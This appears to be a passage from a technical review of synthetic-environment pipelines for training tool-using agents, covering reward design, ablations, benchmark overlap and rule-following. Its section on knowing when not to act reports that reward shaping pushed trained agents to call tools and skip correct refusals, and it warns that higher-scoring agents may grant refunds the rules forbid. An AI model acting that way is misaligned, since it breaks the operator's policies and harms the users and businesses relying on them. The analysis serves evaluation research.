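Agent World Model uses 64 tasks in each training step, with 16 attempts at each task. If the training program draws tasks at random, a step covers about 60 of the 526 domains. Training runs for 96 steps, which makes 6,144 draws, or fewer than two per task on average.

An attempt earns 1 if it completes the task, 0.1 if it completes part of it, and 0 otherwise. If the agent makes a malformed tool call, the program ends the attempt and gives it −1. GRPO then standardizes the 16 rewards for each task, as described earlier, to get each attempt's advantage. If four of the 16 attempts succeed and the others earn 0, each success gets +1.73 and each failure −0.58. If only one succeeds, it gets +3.87. Attempts are compared only with others at the same task, so higher rewards in an easy shop domain don't outweigh lower ones in a hard airline domain.

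Because advantages are divided by the group's standard deviation, a small difference in reward counts as much as a large one when it is the only difference within the group. If one attempt completes part of the task and earns 0.1 while the other 15 earn 0, its advantage is +3.87, the same as for a full success among 15 failures. Similarly, a single attempt with a malformed call gets −3.87 if the other 15 earn 0. The model can therefore learn to format its calls from tasks that it never completes.

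The model learns nothing from a group of attempts at the same task if every attempt earns the same reward. If an agent completes a task 5% of the time and earns 0 otherwise, all attempts fail in 44% of groups of 16 and 66% of groups of eight. More attempts per task make such groups less common but use more computation. Even so, between 24% and 28% of Agent World Model's training tasks, depending on the model, had no successful attempts.

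A developer can also compare each attempt with attempts at other tasks. EnvScaler uses Reinforce++, a method that standardizes advantages over the whole batch. AutoForge, a 2025 pipeline that builds its domains from tool documentation, compares attempts within each environment. The table shows the simplest form of each method for a batch of two shop tasks and two airline tasks, with four attempts at each. The agent succeeds in all four attempts at one shop task and two at the other, and in two attempts at one airline task and none at the other.

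| Attempt | Compared within its task | Compared within its domain | Compared with the whole batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on the shop task it always solves | 0 | +0.58 | +1 |
| Failure on the other shop task | −1 | −1.73 | −1 |
| Success on the airline task it sometimes solves | +1 | +1.73 | +1 |
| Failure on the airline task it never solves | 0 | −0.58 | −1 |

Comparing within a domain gets some signal from tied groups and gives more credit for success in the harder domain. But like the other comparisons wider than a single task, it also penalizes every attempt at an impossible task, which a comparison within the task would ignore. This is a serious drawback in a generated collection, because faulty software makes some tasks impossible.

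AutoForge's ten environments are not public, which is why Wang and colleagues could not compare it with their own system. They did test other parts of their recipe on the same 526 domains:

| Version | 4B, BFCL | 4B, τ²-bench | 8B, BFCL | 8B, τ²-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 54.9 | 15.8 | 53.8 | 26.4 |
| Full recipe | 64.5 | 22.6 | 65.9 | 33.5 |
| Only code decides success | 55.7 | 14.9 | 60.0 | 29.6 |
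| A model decides success from the transcript alone | 51.9 | 15.7 | 55.5 | 26.4 |
| Training on the full conversation history | 55.4 | 15.9 | – | – |

The full recipe combines code checks with a judging model and trains the agent on a history containing only the latest few turns. For the 4B model, changing either choice removed nearly all the benefit, so the domains alone didn't produce the gain.

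When Wang and colleagues trained the 4B model on shortened histories and then gave it full ones, its τ²-bench score fell to 9.4%, well below the untrained model's. An operator who uses such an agent therefore has to shorten conversations the same way they were shortened in training.

Running the tools as code helped too. Wang and colleagues trained other models on the same tasks and tools but had GPT-5 simulate the tool results. The 14B model's τ²-bench score fell from 36.7% to 31.4% after training with simulated tools and rose to 39.0% with coded ones. The 4B model got much worse after training on only ten domains, but its results improved with 100 and again with 526.

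### How unfamiliar the benchmarks were

A benchmark can be new to a pipeline without being new to the model. Each collection has at least one possible link to the tests:

| Pipeline | Possible link |
|---|---|
| AgentScaler | The team generated databases and code for τ-bench's own domains, and its second training stage uses specialized domains that the paper doesn't name |
| EnvScaler | Its starting tasks come partly from ToolACE, and several of ToolACE's authors also made ACEBench |
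| Agent World Model | Its themes include retail and travel, and a sample of its domains includes the telecom company AT&T |
| AgentSkiller | Its method for finding new topics leads from hotels to airlines |
| AgentMercury | Its companies and EnterpriseOps-Gym both involve office workflows |
| Agent-World | Its themes come partly from a public list of MCP servers, and MCP-Mark tests agents on such servers |

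Sharing a subject with the benchmark matters less than sharing its rules. A generated airline gives an agent practice with bookings and passengers, which a fair test of new rules could allow. But if the generated airline also has the benchmark's 24-hour cancellation limit, the agent could apply that rule from memory. Language models that write airline policies may well reproduce rules from τ-bench, whose policy has been public since 2024. None of the six papers compares its generated rules with the benchmark's.

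Song and colleagues tested whether similar topics explain their results. They ranked their training domains by how closely each one's theme and tools resembled those in BFCL, then trained separate copies of Qwen3-4B on the most similar half, the least similar half and a random half. All three scored around 32%, compared with 25.4% before training and 34.9% after training on all the domains. This is good evidence that the BFCL gain doesn't depend on familiar topics. But they didn't repeat the test for τ-bench, and embeddings barely change when a limit or fee does.

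Wang and colleagues suspect that EnvScaler's starting tasks overlap with τ²-bench. In their test, EnvScaler's 8B model improved from 26.4% to 39.4% on τ²-bench but fell from 53.8% to 36.8% on BFCL. Song and colleagues, however, found a smaller gain on τ-bench than on BFCL's multi-turn part. The two papers tested different versions and parts of the benchmarks, so neither result settles whether the tasks overlap.

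The interface may have contributed too. In Wang and colleagues' test, every agent has to find tools through one general command and call them through another, which is how Agent World Model's agents trained. Neither EnvScaler's agents nor the untrained models had practiced this, so part of Agent World Model's improvement over the untrained models may also come from learning the interface.

SFT is another way that knowledge of a benchmark could reach the student, because the student is trained on the outputs of a teacher that may already have learned it. EnvScaler's teacher, a 30B Qwen3 model, scores 67.8% on τ-bench's retail tasks and 48.0% on its airline tasks, compared with 46.4% and 30.0% for the 8B student. The student could pick up behavior that the teacher had learned elsewhere, even if the generated domains had nothing in common with the benchmark.

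RL without SFT removes the teacher. Song and colleagues tried this as well. (Their table appears to swap the headings for τ-bench and ACEBench, since its starting scores match the other benchmark's elsewhere in the paper.) With the headings corrected, these are the 8B model's scores:

| Training | BFCL, multi-turn part | τ-bench | ACEBench, agent part |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9 | 38.2 | 60.0 |
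| RL only | 37.6 | 42.3 | 63.1 |
| SFT only | 37.0 | 41.4 | 71.7 |
| SFT, then RL | 41.9 | 44.8 | 72.5 |

RL alone matched SFT on BFCL and τ-bench, so the gains on those benchmarks don't require a teacher model. On ACEBench, most of the gain came with SFT. Some of what the model learns in the generated environments transfers, although the base model may have seen parts of a public benchmark before this training.

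### Better tool use or better rule-following

A higher score on τ²-bench could mean that an agent makes fewer mistakes with its tools or that it follows the policy more closely. The debt-collection study scored documented and grounded checks separately. None of the six pipelines' papers gives a comparable breakdown of errors before and after training.

Sun and colleagues sorted the episodes they rejected from their training data into suitable categories, including invented policy rules, broken policy rules and missing confirmations. They did not apply these categories to the trained agents.

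The difficulty of the tasks offers a clue. Wang and colleagues grouped benchmark tasks by the number of tool calls or actions they need and measured how much the 8B model had improved in each group:

| Tasks | BFCL | τ²-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | +26.7 | +9.3 |
| Medium | +15.3 | +6.2 |
| Hard | +1.1 | +4.5 |

Most of the BFCL gain came from tasks that need few calls, which is consistent with the agent having learned to find its tools and format its calls correctly. Without the penalty for malformed calls, over 20% of attempts still had format errors after 50 training steps. Agents trained with the penalty soon stop making these errors, which alone would raise scores on simple tasks.

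Long tasks remain hard after training. AgentSkiller's 14B model solves over 60% of retail tasks that need six to eight calls but under 20% of those that need more than 14. Its airline accuracy starts near 80% and drops almost to zero beyond 20 calls. In telecom, however, accuracy stays around 50–60% at 12 to 14 calls. Sun and colleagues think the agent has learned the fixed repair procedures, in which extra calls are necessary steps rather than signs of confusion.

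The airline tasks may not be a good test of rule-following, because an agent can improve on them without practice at following a policy. Agent World Model has no operator policies, but its 8B model still rose from 26.5% to 38.5% on τ²-bench's airline tasks. Averaged over all three model sizes, its gains were 4.8 points for airline, 5.1 for retail and 5.9 for telecom. Having the policy does affect airline scores, since GPT-4o's fell by two-thirds when Yao and colleagues removed it. With only 50 airline tasks, some of the change in Agent World Model's score could also be noise.

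A developer could separate gains in tool use from gains in reading rules by running Yao and colleagues' test with and without the policy document, before and after training. Both scores should rise by similar amounts if training mainly improves tool use, but the score with the document should rise more if the agent has also become better at reading rules.

#### Knowing when not to act

The clearest drops in score involve requests that an agent shouldn't simply carry out. BFCL's hallucination part tests whether a model avoids calling a tool when none fits. Training with Agent World Model lowered the 8B model's score on it from 76.4% to 70.8%. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to their format reward, which encourages tool use and penalizes refusals. It requires an agent that takes several turns to make at least one successful call besides the one that lists the tools, so an agent that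 lists the tools and then correctly declines can earn −1.

AgentScaler had a similar problem on ACEBench's Special part, where instructions are ambiguous or incomplete. Fang and colleagues report that the 4B model fell from 84.7% to 76.7% there, and from 85.3% to 70.0% in the Chinese version. The 30B model also lost a few points in both languages, but the 8B model improved. They keep a training episode only if it leaves the database in the correct state or, when no change is needed, contains exactly the expected calls, so the models mostly learn successful tool use.

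In Wang and colleagues' test, EnvScaler's agents changed in the other direction. The 8B model rose from 76.4% to 90.3% on the hallucination part but fell from about 59% to 33% on the parts that test single requests. This looks more like a general reluctance to call tools, or trouble with the unfamiliar interface, than better judgment. Song and colleagues found that SFT did not improve performance on BFCL tasks where a necessary tool is missing, and they point out that their training data contains no such cases.

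An agent with a higher average score may be more likely to grant a refund that the rules forbid, and a developer will notice this only by scoring refusals separately.

### Broad collections and training aimed at failures

All six collections started with a broad range of environments, none built for a particular benchmark. A developer can instead start with the test domain or with the mistakes a model makes.

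Song and colleagues compared their data with APIGen-MT, a set of 5,000 multi-turn episodes set in τ-bench's own two domains. They trained Qwen3-4B on each, without written reasoning:

| Training data | BFCL, multi-turn part | ACEBench, agent part | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.9 | 30.6 | 20.2 |
| APIGen-MT | 3.0 | 32.5 | 33.9 |
| EnvScaler | 17.9 | 41.7 | 18.6 |

Training on APIGen-MT, which uses τ-bench's own domains, raised the τ-bench score by almost 14 points but helped little or not at all on the other two benchmarks. Training on the broad collection improved the scores on those two and slightly lowered the τ-bench score. Song and colleagues suspect that τ-bench depends more on reasoning, which this training left out. They also note that every APIGen-MT episode is a conversation, so the model learned to talk to the user first, even on BFCL tasks where it should have started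 work.

Training like APIGen-MT's may be the better choice for an operator that wants an agent for one business with stable rules, but it gives little indication of how well the agent would follow another operator's rules.

*TRACE* (2026) builds environments around mistakes observed in a model instead of around topics, and it gained 14.1 points on τ²-bench. That is more than Agent World Model's gains of 2 to 7 points and within AgentScaler's range of 11 to 19. The base models and training methods differ, so these figures can't show whether targeting observed mistakes works better than covering a broad range of topics.

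Developers who build new environments from an agent's failures also need to test the trained agent in domains other than the ones where they found those failures, with different rules. Suppose an agent keeps cancelling basic economy tickets that don't qualify. Environments built around that mistake could teach it to check the policy before any cancellation, or could teach it only this airline's conditions. Either would raise its score on the same airline, so that score can't show which one it learned.

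*Agent-World* combines the two approaches. After a round of RL in its broad collection of environments, the system creates new tasks, identifies the kinds on which the agent does badly, and generates more environments and tasks of those kinds for the next round. It therefore doesn't need failures from an outside benchmark to find the agent's weaknesses. However, it can find only the weaknesses that its own tasks expose, and tasks under one fixed rulebook wouldn't reveal that an agent had memorized the rules.
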